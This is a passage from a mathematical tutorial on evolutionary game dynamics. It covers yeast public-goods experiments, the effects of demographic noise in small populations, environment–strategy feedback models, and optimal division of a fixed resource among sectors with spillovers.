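The results of the permanent changes are harder to explain by the number of cells alone, because the final conditions were the same whether the change was sudden or slow. In the model, heavier dilution moves the separatrix. After a sudden change, the old equilibrium lies on the side that leads to extinction, although a stable mixture still exists at the new dilution. An intermediate step gives the culture time to reach a new equilibrium, which is on the survival side when the next change comes. Heavier dilution lengthens the sparse phase of each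 day, when cooperators have the advantage, so the delay should allow their share to build up. All the cultures also survived when Sanchez and Gore raised the dilution gradually.

Each treatment had only six cultures, but the difference between one survivor and six is unlikely to be due to chance. If the speed of the change had no effect, randomly dividing the seven survivors and five failures between the treatments would produce a split this uneven only 1.5% of the time. The size of the effect is less certain. Even six survivors out of six are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true survival rate as low as about 61%.

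Neither variable is enough to predict these outcomes. The share of cooperators can rise both in cultures that are recovering and in cultures on the way to extinction. A culture can also have a high and steady count but too few cooperators. The count may even be highest in a mixture of cooperators and cheaters, as MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) argue in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*. Part of the reason is that yeast continues to use resources to make invertase after the sucrose has run out. When they modelled yeast that stops production in time, cultures without cheaters were the most productive.

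### Cooperators that evolve to keep more sugar

Sanchez and Gore's map describes two fixed strains over a few weeks at most, but over longer periods the strains can change. In *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation*, Raj and Saini (2024) grew equal numbers of cooperators and cheaters together in sucrose and diluted them 100-fold each day. Cooperators made up about 30% of the cells after one day. After 200 generations, they made up about 70% in all six replicate lines.

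A rise in share could come from the feedback on density without any evolution, so Raj and Saini also tested the evolved cells against their ancestors. Evolved cooperators made up about half of a culture after a day of competition with ancestral cheaters, compared with 30% for ancestral cooperators. Evolved cheaters did no better than ancestral ones. In all six lines, the cooperators had extra copies of DNA regions with genes for sugar transporters, which probably helped them take up more of the sugar before it drifted away. Raj and Saini inferred this benefit from the genomes, and biologists know little about how these transporters work.

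Cheaters were not necessary for the change. Cooperators that evolved alone in sucrose improved about as much against ancestral cheaters.

Lindsay, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental evolution of yeast shows that public-goods upregulation can evolve*, grew producers with a stronger competitor, a non-producing strain that can import sucrose and digest it internally. This strain grows even without producers, though more slowly than producers do. In one-day competitions it beat producers at every starting share from 0.9% to 90%, and a model based on those competitions would predict that producers disappear. But in three cultures diluted 600-fold each day for about 100 generations, the producers' share fell from 10% to 6% and then levelled off.

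The surviving producers had evolved to make more invertase, which is surprising, since extra enzyme should benefit the non-producers too. Lindsay and colleagues added a second copy of *SUC2* to the original producers and found two reasons why it helps:

- Extra enzyme raises the sugar concentration, and yeast uses sugar less efficiently when it has more. This harms non-producers relatively more, because producers already live in a higher concentration near their own surface. At 0.05% sucrose instead of 1%, where this loss of efficiency is weak or absent, the extra copy gave no advantage.
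- The extra sugar also leads producers to make more transporters, so they capture a larger proportion of what they release. In a strain with only one transporter gene, the extra copy of *SUC2* was a disadvantage.

So the fraction of sugar that a producer keeps, which a modeller might treat as a constant, is partly determined by the system itself. In Raj and Saini's model, a larger fraction raises the equilibrium share of cooperators, while the amount of sugar each cell produces hardly affects it.

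Evolution may be too slow to save a culture that is already collapsing. In *Positive interactions within and between populations decrease the likelihood of evolutionary rescue*, Goldberg and Friedman (2021) simulated populations that decline after a sudden stress while better-adapted mutants appear at random. If growth depends on a minimum number of individuals, mutants must appear and multiply before the total falls below that number. A mutant that arises later dies out, even though it would have survived in a larger population. Cheaters made it even less likely that evolution would rescue the population.

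### Designing such an experiment

Cultures that start at the same share but different densities show whether the population passes the closure test. A grid of starting shares and densities, like Sanchez and Gore's, can also reveal a separatrix, and more cultures near the equilibrium help distinguish a spiral from a direct approach. Measuring the share and the total in the same culture at the same time lets the experimenter multiply them to get the count of each type.

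The dilution factor should stay fixed while the density is free to change. A parallel set of cultures with the same starting density every day would be a useful control, because resetting the density breaks the feedback between density and shares. Pure cultures are also necessary, since without them Sanchez and Gore could not have separated the effect of cheaters from the effect of dilution. Another control is a medium in which the enzyme is useless. Raj and Saini's two strains remained at equal shares after a day in glucose, so neither the missing gene nor the genetic marker that replaced it was a disadvantage in itself.

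Measurements are least reliable near a collapse, when they matter most. Sanchez and Gore ignored cloudiness readings below their instrument's detection limit, about 84 cells per microlitre. They also report noisier shares at low density. If the cytometer detects only 100 cells and 10 are cooperators, the standard error of the cooperators' share is 3 percentage points. Counting more cells reduces this error, but a nearly extinct culture may not contain enough.

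Assessing resilience requires disturbing the cultures. Shocks of several strengths, with more than six replicates near the strength at which survival becomes uncertain, would locate that threshold more precisely than the original tests did. *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* (2018) uses the same kind of yeast system to develop a gentler method based on how fast a population recovers from disturbances that do not destroy it.

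Even a complete map built from daily measurements does not show what happens within a day, when a culture at equilibrium grows from about 87 to 57,800 cells per microlitre and passes through both the sparse and the dense phase. A good fit also does not establish the mechanism. Sanchez and Gore based the form of their model partly on growth curves they had measured under different conditions, with uncovered plates and little shaking, and they warn against transferring the fitted values to the main experiment. They expect changes in temperature, acidity or sugar to have effects similar to those of dilution, but they tested only dilution.

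Shaken cultures also exclude the effects of space. In Funk and Hauert (2019), *Directed migration shapes cooperation in spatial ecological public goods games*, populations that would die out when well mixed can survive by forming patches. Survival is more likely if cooperators move towards each other, and less likely if they flee from defectors, which spreads them too thinly. Park and Gokhale (2019), in *Ecological feedback on diffusion dynamics*, find that extinction is also more likely if defectors move slowly where the population is sparse. A colony on a surface could therefore have a different separatrix, or survive from starting points that would lead to extinction in a flask.

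## Allowing for chance in small populations

The equations for yeast treat the number of cells as a smooth quantity. This is harmless at 60,000 cells per microlitre but less safe after a shock that leaves about 31 cooperators in a well, because cells divide and die one at a time, at random moments.

### Births and deaths one at a time

Suppose that each individual of type i gives birth at rate b_i and dies at rate d_i. In a short time dt, the count N_i rises by 1 with probability b_i N_i dt and falls by 1 with probability d_i N_i dt. The change in the count therefore has

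mean (b_i − d_i) N_i dt and variance (b_i + d_i) N_i dt

The smooth equation keeps only the mean, which depends on the fitness g_i = b_i − d_i. The size of random fluctuations depends on the type's turnover, v_i = b_i + d_i. Their standard deviation grows with the square root of the count, so fluctuations are smaller relative to the population when the population is large.

Types with equal fitness can face very different risks. Type A in the first section grew at 5% a day, which is compatible with many birth and death rates. If births outnumber deaths, one individual's descendants eventually die out with probability d/b, so for ten individuals the probability is (d/b)^10:

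| Births and deaths per head, per day | Turnover | Chance that a group of ten dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 and 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.7% |
| 1.05 and 1.00 | 2.05 | 61% |

### Selection for low turnover

Turnover also affects the average change in shares. Let x be the share of type 1 in a population of N individuals of two types. Four events can change it:

| Event | Rate | Change in x |
|---|---|---|
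| birth of type 1 | b_1 N x | +(1 − x)/(N + 1) |
| death of type 1 | d_1 N x | −(1 − x)/(N − 1) |
| birth of type 2 | b_2 N (1 − x) | −x/(N + 1) |
| death of type 2 | d_2 N (1 − x) | +x/(N − 1) |

We multiply each rate by its change and add the results. For large N, N/(N + 1) is close to 1 − 1/N and N/(N − 1) is close to 1 + 1/N, so the average rate of change is

x(1 − x) [g_1 − g_2 + (v_2 − v_1)/N]

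If the two types have equal net growth, the term x(1 − x)(v_2 − v_1)/N remains, and the type with less turnover gains share on average. A death changes the shares more than a birth does because it leaves a smaller population. If five of ten individuals are type 1, a type 1 birth raises that type's share from 50% to 54.5%, but a type 1 death lowers it to 44.4%. A type with higher turnover has more of both events, so it loses share on average.

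Suppose that N = 1,000 and that the birth and death rates are each 0.1 a day for type 1 and 0.35 a day for type 2. Turnover, the sum of the two rates, is then 0.5 a day higher for type 2, which is equivalent to a fitness advantage of 0.0005 a day for type 1. When the shares are equal, type 1's share rises by 0.0125 percentage points a day on average, but random changes typically move it by about 1 point a day.

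The bias still has a large effect in the long run. As long as the population as a whole survives, type 1 eventually replaces type 2 with probability

v_2 x / [v_1 (1 − x) + v_2 x]

From equal shares, this is 0.7/0.9, or 78%. The formula does not contain N because the bias and the variance of the random movement are both proportional to 1/N. A larger population only makes the wait longer. Bhat and Guttal (2024), in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics for finite populations and the noise-induced reversal of selection*, derive the same share equation for any number of types. They note that when types also differ in fitness, the fitness difference dominates in large populations. In the example, the fitness disadvantage that cancels the benefit of low turnover is 0.0005 a day when N is 1,000 and 0.0000005 a day when N is a million.

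The effect disappears if N is fixed, because a birth and a death then change the share by equal amounts. A simulation that removes one individual for every birth therefore does not show it.

Chance can also favour a type that raises the total population. *Exploiting fast-variables to understand population dynamics and evolution* (2017) explains that a newcomer can take over a small population more easily than a large one. For example, producers of a public good might reach 1,000 individuals on their own and non-producers 500, with no other difference between the types. A single producer then replaces the non-producers with probability 1/500, while a single non-producer replaces the producers with probability 1/1,000. *Demographic noise can reverse the direction of deterministic selection* (2016) shows that this difference can outweigh a small disadvantage from producing the good.

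### Games in a population of fixed size

Even when N is fixed, chance can overturn the predictions of the replicator equation. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) reviews the Moran process, in which an individual reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness and its offspring replaces a random member of the population. Fitness is 1 − w plus w times the payoff, where w is again the strength of selection.

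In the stag hunt from the second section, hare hunters spread only if they start above 25%. According to the replicator equation, a single hare hunter among 99 stag hunters always fails. In the Moran process with w = 0.001, it takes over with probability 1.02%, slightly more than the 1% for a neutral newcomer, whose fitness equals everyone else's. Traulsen and Hauert show that, for large populations and very weak selection, a newcomer is more likely to take over than a neutral one if the threshold it has to cross is below one third. If Nw is much larger than 1, a disadvantaged newcomer almost never takes over, in line with the replicator equation.

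Chance also determines which mixture prevails when several are equivalent under the replicator equation. For example, in a hawk–dove game where an injury costs twice the value of the prize, half the animals can always fight, or every animal can fight half the time. Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers (2026), in *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games*, study this game in a population of pure hawks, pure doves and mixers, which play both strategies. Selection quickly makes hawks and doves equally common but does not determine the share of mixers. Chance then moves this share until either the mixers or the pure types are gone.

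Nunn and colleagues find that the mixers' probability of winning levels off below 1 as the population grows, contrary to a common argument that they should almost always win in large populations. If the three types start in equal numbers, the mixers win only slightly more than half the time. Simulations with 2,000 animals agree with this theory. Once the mixers have taken over, however, a few pure hawks and doves have almost no chance of replacing them.

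### Why closed loops end in extinction

In rock–paper–scissors with equal wins and losses, the eigenvalues at the centre have zero real part, and the smooth equations give closed loops. Dobrinevski and Frey (2010) study these loops in a finite population in *Extinction in neutrally stable stochastic Lotka-Volterra models*. In their model, individuals meet at random and the loser turns into the winner's type, so N stays fixed. The smooth equations are the replicator equation with wins and losses of 1, and they keep the product abc of the three shares a, b and c constant. The product is 1/27 at the centre and zero if any type is extinct.

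Chance makes the product fall on average. A meeting between the types with shares a and b raises one of these shares by 1/N and lowers the other by 1/N. To first order, such changes cancel on average over all meetings, because the smooth equations conserve the product. But each meeting also changes abc by the second-order amount −c/N². Meetings between these two types happen at rate N ab, so they lower the product at rate abc/N. The other two pairs contribute the same amount, and the average product P obeys

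dP/dt = −3P/N

It halves every 0.23N units of time. For N = 200 that is 46 units, or about four turns around the centre, and for N = 20,000 it is about 420 turns. Nothing pulls the population back to its original loop, so it wanders until one type dies out. One of the remaining two types then beats the other, leaving a single survivor.

If wins exceed losses, selection pulls the population towards the centre while chance pushes it outwards. Suppose that a winner gains 1 and a loser loses s, with s below 1. For the Moran process under weak selection, Traulsen and Hauert give a critical size

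N_c = 2 + 42/[w(1 − s)]

With w = 0.1 and s = 0.5, this is 842. Below it, the average drift is outwards, and one type soon takes over. The formula averages over all possible mixes, so the boundary is approximate.

The shared payoff shocks that produced limit cycles in the third section do not average out as N grows, and they need not cause extinctions. In simulations of finite populations by Wang and colleagues, such shocks kept all three strategies in rock–paper–scissors alive, whereas at least one died out without them.

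### Fluctuations around a stable mix

Near a stable rest point, chance may do no more than blur the counts. Wang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Stochastic fluctuations in an eco-evolutionary game dynamics with environmental feedbacks*, let the population size vary. With p_i = N_i/Ω, where Ω sets the capacity of the habitat, type i has a birth rate per head of

exp(1 − p_1 − p_2 + a_i1 p_1 + a_i2 p_2)

Every individual dies at rate 0.1. The payoffs are −10 from an individual's own type and 1 from the other, so each type mainly limits itself. With Ω = 10,000, the smooth equations have a rest point with about 3,000 individuals of each type, and the simulated counts stayed close to it for ten million steps.

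The variance was proportional to Ω in both the theory and the simulations. For these payoffs, the equations give a variance of Ω/11 for each count, so the standard deviation is about 30 individuals, or 1% of the count. With Ω = 100, it would be 3 individuals out of 30, or 10%, although the approximation is less reliable at such small sizes.

### Oscillations that chance keeps alive

If the smooth path spirals into its rest point, chance can sustain the oscillation indefinitely. Caruso, Menegazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Resonant Amplification of Demographic Noise in Stochastic Common-Pool Resource Dynamics*, model 200 people who harvest a resource of at most 1,000 units. Cooperators harvest at 0.5 times the resource's regrowth rate and defectors at 1.5 times. People tend to switch to defection when the resource is plentiful and to cooperation when it is scarce. Harvesting, regrowth and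 switching happen as separate random events.

The smooth version has a stable rest point with 75% cooperators and the resource at 25% of its maximum. Its eigenvalues are −0.125 ± 0.41i, so a disturbance oscillates with a period of about 15 units of time and shrinks to 15% of its size each period. Caruso and colleagues prove that the smooth equations have no closed loops, using a weighted-area argument like the one for three types in the third section.

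In the simulation, the oscillations never die out. Each random event starts a small damped oscillation with the same period, and new ones start before the old ones fade. The equations linearised around the rest point give standard deviations of 7 percentage points for the share of cooperators and 4 for the resource. With 100 times as many people and resource units, both would be ten times smaller. The timing of the peaks drifts, so these are quasi-cycles rather than a limit cycle. *Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations* (2009) finds the same behaviour where mutation is frequent enough for the smooth equations to settle at a steady mix.

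Caruso and colleagues compare their model with 63 years of fish landings, but this evidence is weak. Of 188 series, 162 have their strongest fluctuation at the lowest frequency the record can resolve, one cycle in 63 years. Only 11 peak at two cycles in 63 years, a pattern the paper links to low-income countries with small-scale fisheries, and it is hard to identify a period from two cycles. The paper describes the model for high-income countries as overdamped, meaning it returns to rest without oscillating. But with the parameters given, the equations oscillate with a period of 61 to 63 years, which a record of this length cannot distinguish from a slow trend.

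### When to simulate individuals

A modeller can start from the smooth solution and make four checks:

1. **Rare types.** Find the lowest count n that each type reaches. If a type then grows at rate g with turnover v, its risk of dying out is about e^(−2gn/v). The risk is below 1% if n exceeds 2.3v/g, which is about 12 individuals for the first type in the table at the start of this section and 95 for the second.
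2. **Small fitness differences.** Multiply the fitness difference that decides the outcome by N. If the result is not at least ten times the turnover, chance may decide instead. With a difference of 0.02 a day and a turnover of 2, N should be at least 1,000.
3. **Time.** Compare the period of interest with the time that chance needs to eliminate a type. Dobrinevski and Frey report that this time grows exponentially with N if the smooth equations have a stable mix, in proportion to N if they have closed loops, and only with the logarithm of N if their paths approach extinction.
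4. **Damped oscillations.** If the smooth path spirals inwards, calculate the standard deviation from the linearised equations, as in the fishery example, and decide whether fluctuations of that size matter.

If the model passes all four checks, the smooth equations are enough. If it fails any of them but every type stays numerous, adding random terms to the smooth equations usually suffices. *Stochastic differential equations for evolutionary dynamics with demographic noise and mutations* (2012) reports that the computing time for this method does not depend on N, whereas the time for simulating individuals grows in proportion to N. But the method gives systematic errors when some type is nearly absent for a long time, so a model that fails the check for rare types needs a simulation of individuals. That simulation should let N vary unless something holds it fixed, because a fixed N leaves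 out selection for low turnover.

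## Making the division of resources part of the model

In the fishery model of the previous section, the harvesters changed the resource, and the state of the resource changed their behaviour. Resources in such a model are endogenous, meaning that the model determines them instead of fixing them in advance. The resource may be a stock that the types use up or restore over time, like fish or clean water. It may also be a fixed supply, like a budget, that someone divides again whenever the numbers of each type change.

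### A stock that the types use up or restore

Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, analyse two types that share an environment, one with low impact on it and one with high impact. Let x be the share of the low-impact type, and let e_L and e_H be the two types' efforts. A renewable stock m, such as fish, follows

dm/dt = r m(1 − m/k) − q m [e_L x + e_H (1 − x)]

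where r is the stock's growth rate, k is the largest stock the habitat can hold, and q converts effort into catch. A pollutant that both types emit, and that decays at rate u, follows

dm/dt = e_L x + e_H (1 − x) − u m

Tilman and colleagues convert both stocks to an environmental quality n. It is 0 at the level where the environment settles if everyone has high impact, and 1 where it settles if everyone has low impact. The pollutant equation becomes

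dn/dt = ε(x − n)

so quality always moves towards the current share of the low-impact type. The number ε measures how fast it does so compared with the shares. The fish equation has the same form, except that the speed also depends on the stock.

Payoffs vary linearly with x and n, so four numbers describe them:

| Environment | Everyone else has | Gain from switching | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
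| rich | low impact | to high impact, "leading a gold rush" | G_lead |
| rich | high impact | to high impact, "following a gold rush" | G_follow |
| poor | high impact | to low impact, "leading an environmental movement" | M_lead |
| poor | low impact | to low impact, "following an environmental movement" | M_follow |

The fitness advantage of the low-impact type is then

(1 − n)[M_follow x + M_lead (1 − x)] − n[G_lead x + G_follow (1 − x)]

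and dx/dt is x(1 − x) times this advantage.

### When shares and environment settle or cycle

If both incentives to lead are negative, an individual who changes first does worse. Each pure population is then stable, and the starting point determines which one the population reaches. If both are positive, neither pure population is stable, and the result is a stable mix or a limit cycle. Tilman and colleagues find that a cycle in this case requires both incentives to follow to be positive, G_follow × M_follow to exceed G_lead × M_lead, and ε to be below a critical value.

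One of their examples has G_lead = 2, G_follow = 1, M_lead = 1 and M_follow = 3. The products are 3 and 2, so a cycle is possible. The low-impact type's advantage is 1 + 2x − n(2 + 3x). At a rest point n equals x and the advantage is zero, so 1 − 3x² = 0 and both x and n are 0.577. The eigenvalues at this point have a positive product and add up to 0.065 − ε, so the mix is stable if ε is above 0.065 and unstable if it is below. At ε = 1, shares and environment settle after a few damped oscillations with a period of about 8 time units.

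A cycle requires a slow environment because two effects compete. At the rest point, an increase in the low-impact type makes low impact more attractive, since following has a higher payoff than leading. This pushes the shares away from balance. The environment then improves, which makes high impact more attractive and pulls the shares back. If the improvement comes too late, the shares overshoot.

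When ε is very small, the overshoot becomes a series of jumps. If n stayed fixed between 0.5 and 0.6, a population made up entirely of either type would resist invasion by the other. A population of almost only low-impact members therefore stays that way until n rises above 0.6, and somewhat longer, because the rare high-impact type has to multiply first. Once the high-impact type has taken over, n has to fall below 0.5 before the low-impact type can return.

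If only one of the incentives to lead is positive, the speed of the environment can determine which outcomes are possible. With G_lead = −1/8, G_follow = 4, M_lead = 2 and M_follow = 1, a population of only low-impact members is always stable. A mix with 41% low-impact members is also stable if ε exceeds 0.26. Below that value, the population can cycle instead, and if the environment is slower still, every starting mix ends with only low-impact members.

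Tilman and colleagues apply the conditions to grasses and legumes. Legumes fix nitrogen, which slowly leaks into the soil and benefits grasses. Each plant can invade when the soil favours it, and an established species usually spreads more easily than a first arrival, so the incentive to follow a change should be larger than the incentive to lead it. Cycles are then possible if nitrogen leaks slowly enough. The argument relies on plausible signs and rankings of the incentives, not on measurements.

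### Harvesting a common stock

In the simplest model, harvesters of a common stock never cycle between cutting back when fish are scarce and returning when they recover. Suppose effort e earns (p q m − b)e, where p is the price of fish and b is the cost of a unit of effort. The high-effort type's advantage is (e_H − e_L)(p q m − b), which depends on the stock m but not on the shares. Following therefore pays as much as leading, and nothing pushes the shares away from balance.

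For example, let r, k, q and p all be 1, with b = 0.4, e_L = 0.3 and e_H = 0.8. The stock settles where fishing just breaks even, at 0.4. Average effort must then be 0.6, so 40% of harvesters are low-effort. If regrowth speeds up to r = 1.2, the stock still settles at 0.4, but the share of low-effort harvesters falls to 16%, and the added fishing takes all the extra growth.

Tilman and colleagues extended the model in two ways. Making the price fall as the catch grows did not produce cycles, because the price affects all harvesters in the same way. Cycles did appear when harvesters became more efficient as more people used their technique, because this raises the incentive to follow others.

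### An environment with no regrowth of its own

Another common equation omits the resource's own dynamics:

dn/dt = ε n(1 − n)[θx − (1 − x)]

Cooperators, with share x, restore the environment at rate θ, and defectors degrade it at rate 1. *Fluctuating resource availability stabilizes coexistence beyond the oscillatory tragedy of the commons* (Chen, Guan and Wu, 2026) combines this feedback with the prisoner's dilemma from the second section, which is the game in a rich environment. In a poor environment, the two rows of the payoff matrix swap places, so cooperators do better. The cooperators' advantage is (1 + x)(1 − 2n), where n is the state of the environment, from 0 (poor) to 1 (rich). When θ = 1, the system moves in closed loops for any value of ε, as in rock–paper–scissors with equal wins and losses.

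Raising the payoff between two defectors in the rich environment from 1 to 2 changes the advantage to 1 + x − n(3 + x). The rest point at x = 1/2 and n = 3/7 is then unstable at every speed. Paths spiral outwards towards the corners, so the population swings between nearly all cooperators and nearly all defectors while the environment swings between rich and ruined. Chen and colleagues show that random variation in the amount of resource available can stabilise the mix.

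Speed makes no difference here because the environment does not tend to return to a level of its own, so nothing damps the oscillations. The model of Bairagya and colleagues, which also tracks N, omits regrowth too, for simplicity. Tilman and colleagues show that the equation describes an environment whose parts all tip at the same mix of types. If the tipping points differ, speed matters again. A modeller who finds persistent cycles with this equation should therefore check whether they remain when a small amount of regrowth is added.

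### When the stock adjusts fast

If the stock changes much faster than the shares, it is always close to the level at which it would settle for the current mix. We can then set dm/dt = 0, solve for m, and substitute the result into the fitnesses. In the fishing example m = 0.2 + 0.5x, which gives this payoff matrix:

| Payoff to | when others have low effort | when others have high effort |
|---|---|---|
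| Low effort | 0.09 | −0.06 |
| High effort | 0.24 | −0.16 |

The entries have the same pattern as for hawks and doves, with each type doing better when the other is common. The harvesters never meet, but each one's catch affects the others by reducing the stock. The replicator equation for this matrix settles at 40% low-effort harvesters, as the full model does.

The substitution does not always produce a matrix. In the fishery model of Caruso and colleagues, an individual's harvest may depend on whom it interacts with, and the reduced equation then contains x² as well as x. It is an ordinary pairwise game only if two cooperators and two defectors together harvest as much as two mixed pairs. Their simulations meet this condition, and the reduced equation is

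dx/dt = x(1 − x)(3 − 4x)

The reduced equation has the correct rest point of 75% cooperators but gives the wrong path to it. Near that point it predicts a direct return at rate 0.75, while the full equations oscillate and return at rate 0.125. The two rates are much closer if people change their behaviour 20 times more slowly, at 0.038 for the reduced equation and 0.046 for the full model. The paper's main text describes the reduction as the limit of a slow resource, but the derivation requires a fast one.

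The reduction can also miss a cycle. In the example with G_lead = 2, it gives an advantage of 1 − 3x², so the mix at x = 0.577 always appears stable, but the full model cycles when ε is below 0.065. *Different Environment Feedback in Fast-slow Eco-evolutionary Dynamics* (2021) assumes instead that strategies change fast and the resource changes slowly, and calls this natural in ecological applications, so the reduction is least safe where ecologists would most often want to use it.

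Sometimes the resource is itself a population of several types. *A mathematical framework of consumer—resource dynamics* (Bratus, Drozhzhin and Novozhilov, 2025) models a community of replicating molecules and the viruses that attack it, using absolute amounts so that everything can die out. Suppose three molecules each help the next one replicate, in a circle, and all decay at rate 0.5. With a crowding strength of 0.1, the total amount has a stable equilibrium at about 30 and an unstable one at 1.8. If the molecules start in equal amounts with a total below 1.8, they all disappear.

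The viruses limit their own growth, so at a rest point their amounts depend only on those of the molecules, and we can eliminate them from the equations as we did the fish. If a virus attacks all three molecules equally and lowers each one's effective payoff from every molecule by 0.1, the unstable total rises to 2.8 and the stable one falls to about 24. If the reduction is more than about 0.2, no positive rest point remains and the community dies out whatever its starting amounts.

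### Dividing a fixed supply

Now suppose that a planner divides a fixed supply R among sectors, which are groups that each produce one kind of output. Sector j has N_j individuals, receives K_j, and produces

Y_j = K_j^α N_j^η

The planner values this output at w_j Y_j^s / s, where w_j is the sector's weight. If s is below 1, each further unit of output adds less value. Every individual costs c, so the total value is

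W = Σ w_j Y_j^s / s − c Σ N_j

At the best split, one more unit of the resource adds the same value in every sector. Otherwise the planner could gain by moving a unit to a sector where it adds more. This common value is the *shadow price* λ, the amount by which total value would rise if the planner had one more unit to divide. Nobody pays it, but it measures how scarce the resource is. In symbols,

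α w_j K_j^(αs−1) N_j^(ηs) = λ

and solving for K_j shows that

K_j is proportional to (w_j N_j^(ηs))^(1/(1−αs))

This requires αs to be below 1. If αs is above 1, each additional unit is worth more than the last, so the planner does best by giving everything to one sector.

Suppose α = s = 1/2 and η = 1, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If R = 100 and each sector has 100 individuals, the best split of R is 63.2 to 36.8, and the shadow price is 0.134.

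### What one more individual is worth

An additional individual in sector 1 raises that sector's output directly. It also makes resources more useful there, so the planner will move some over from sector 2. By the *envelope theorem*, we can ignore this shift when finding the individual's value. At the best split, moving a little of the resource between sectors gains as much in one as it loses in the other, so to a first approximation the shift adds nothing.

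We can check this by adding ten individuals to sector 1. Total value before costs starts at 53.5. It rises by 1.651 if the division of resources stays the same and by 1.656 if the planner re-divides them. Adding a single individual raises it by 0.17, and the difference between the two cases is then about 0.00005.

The individual's own marginal value, meaning what it adds to its own sector's valued output minus its cost, is therefore

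V_j = w_j η K_j^(αs) N_j^(ηs−1) − c = (η/α) λ K_j / N_j − c

The second form follows from the condition for the best split. *Agentic Hives* (Garnier, 2026) uses this scheme for families of AI agents that share several computing resources, each with a shadow price. A central orchestrator divides the resources, and each family grows at rate V_j. Garnier writes 1 − σ for s. We can use the same growth rule here, with one resource and no direct effects of one sector on another's output.

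### How the split creates frequency dependence

All sectors have the same λ and c, so the differences in fitness depend only on resources per head, K_j/N_j. If k_j = K_j/R is the sector's share of the resource and x_j its share of the population, the replicator equation becomes

dx_j/dt = φ(k_j − x_j), with φ = (η/α) λR/N

A sector's share of the population moves towards its share of the resource. The model passes the closure test because the factor φ is positive and the same for all sectors, and k_j depends only on the shares. N affects only how fast the shares change. With unequal costs the model would fail the test, because the difference in costs doesn't shrink as φ does when the population grows.

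The split alone can create frequency dependence, as it does when η = 2 and the other values are unchanged. If each sector always received half of R, each one's fitness would be constant, because ηs = 1 and the count drops out of V_j. Sector 1 would then always take over because it has the higher weight. If the planner instead divides R to maximize total value, sector 2 takes over whenever it starts with more than 83.5% of the population. At that size, it receives so much of the resource that its members are worth more than those of sector 1.

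### The threshold s(α + η) = 1

The formula for the best split gives

K_j/N_j proportional to w_j^(1/(1−αs)) N_j^((s(α+η)−1)/(1−αs))

If s(α + η) is below 1, a sector has fewer resources per head the larger it is, so a rare sector always recovers and both survive. If it is above 1, a larger sector has more per head and one sector takes over. With equal weights, it is the one that starts larger. Unequal weights change the starting share a sector needs to take over. At exactly 1, size has no effect and the sector with the higher weight takes over.

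When both survive, their shares settle where

N_1/N_2 = (w_1/w_2)^(1/(1−s(α+η)))

In the worked example, s(α + η) is 3/4, so the ratio of sector 1's population to sector 2's is 1.5⁴ = 5.06, and sector 1 settles at 83.5% of the total. If the cost per individual is 0.1 and R is 100, sector 1 has 329 members and sector 2 has 65.

A weight only one and a half times as large thus gives sector 1 five times as many members, and the result is very sensitive to s:

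| s | s(α + η) | Final share of sector 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 65.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 83.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 98.3% |
| 2/3 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 100% if it starts above 11.6%, otherwise 0% |

A modeller who estimates s as 0.6 with an error of 0.1 cannot tell whether sector 2 will keep a sixth of the population or disappear.

The threshold concerns only the shares. The total stays bounded if ηs is below 1, because even in a sector that has all of R, each new member adds less value than the last. At s = 0.8, for example, one sector takes over and then settles at a finite size.

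### Logarithmic value

As s approaches zero, the model approaches one with logarithmic value, in which the planner values output at w_j ln Y_j. Since

w_j ln Y_j = w_j (α ln K_j + η ln N_j)

the counts and the resources appear in separate terms. The best split gives each sector a part of R in proportion to its weight, here 60 to 40, and a sector with one member receives as much as a sector with a thousand.

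With logarithmic value, the own marginal value becomes w_j η/N_j − c, so each sector settles at w_j η/c members and sector 1 makes up 60% of the population. These sizes don't depend on K_j or R, so doubling the supply raises output but doesn't change the size of any sector. In the example with s = 1/2, by contrast, the total population grows with the square root of R. Choosing logarithmic value for convenience therefore means assuming that the supply has no effect on the populations.

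### Dividing in proportion to numbers

A simpler rule is to give every individual the same amount, R/N. If fitness depended only on what each individual receives, this rule would end selection altogether. But when a sector grows at its own marginal value, the weights and the counts still matter:

V_j = w_j η (R/N)^(αs) N_j^(s(α+η)−1) − c

The threshold is the same as before. So is the rest point, because at the best split's rest point all sectors already have equal resources per head. The two rules differ only away from it. With 200 individuals and R = 100, they compare as follows:

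| Share of sector 1 | Its part of R at the best split | Its growth advantage, best split | Its growth advantage, equal amounts per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 0.223 | 0.147 |
| 50% | 63.2% | 0.071 | 0.053 |
| 83.5% | 83.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 92.4% | −0.075 | −0.053 |

The best split gives a rare sector more than its proportional share, so the sector returns faster. When the sector's population share is 10%, the best split also yields 2.4% more value before costs than giving equal amounts per head.

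The envelope theorem doesn't apply to the proportional rule. When the sectors are equal in size, a new member of sector 1 adds 0.160 to that sector's valued output but raises total value before costs by 0.173, because the newcomer draws resources from sector 2, where they are worth less. A planner who used own marginal values to decide where to add people would therefore undervalue sector 1.

The final mix can depend on the rule for dividing R. If each sector always receives half of R, sector 1 settles at 69.2% instead of 83.5%. Under logarithmic value, however, the growth rates and the final mix are the same for any split that gives every sector some of R.

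## Adding several sectors and the spillovers between them

In the previous section, sectors affected each other only by competing for the same resource. They can also help or hinder each other directly. A training college makes nearby workshops more productive, and a factory that pollutes a river reduces the catch of the fishery downstream. Economists call such direct effects spillovers or externalities.

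### The spillover matrix

To include spillovers, we multiply sector j's output by a factor N_k^(γ_jk) for every other sector k:

Y_j = K_j^α N_j^(η_j) × Π N_k^(γ_jk)

Garnier's model includes spillovers in this form. The exponent γ_jk is the percentage by which Y_j changes when sector k grows by 1%. Sector k helps sector j if the exponent is positive and hinders it if the exponent is negative. For example, doubling sector k multiplies Y_j by 1.41 if γ_jk is 0.5 and by 0.71 if it is −0.5.

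The exponents form the spillover matrix. Row j lists the effects of the other sectors on sector j, and column k lists the effects of sector k on the others. The matrix need not be symmetric. For example, the factory harms the fishery, but the fishery has no effect on the factory.

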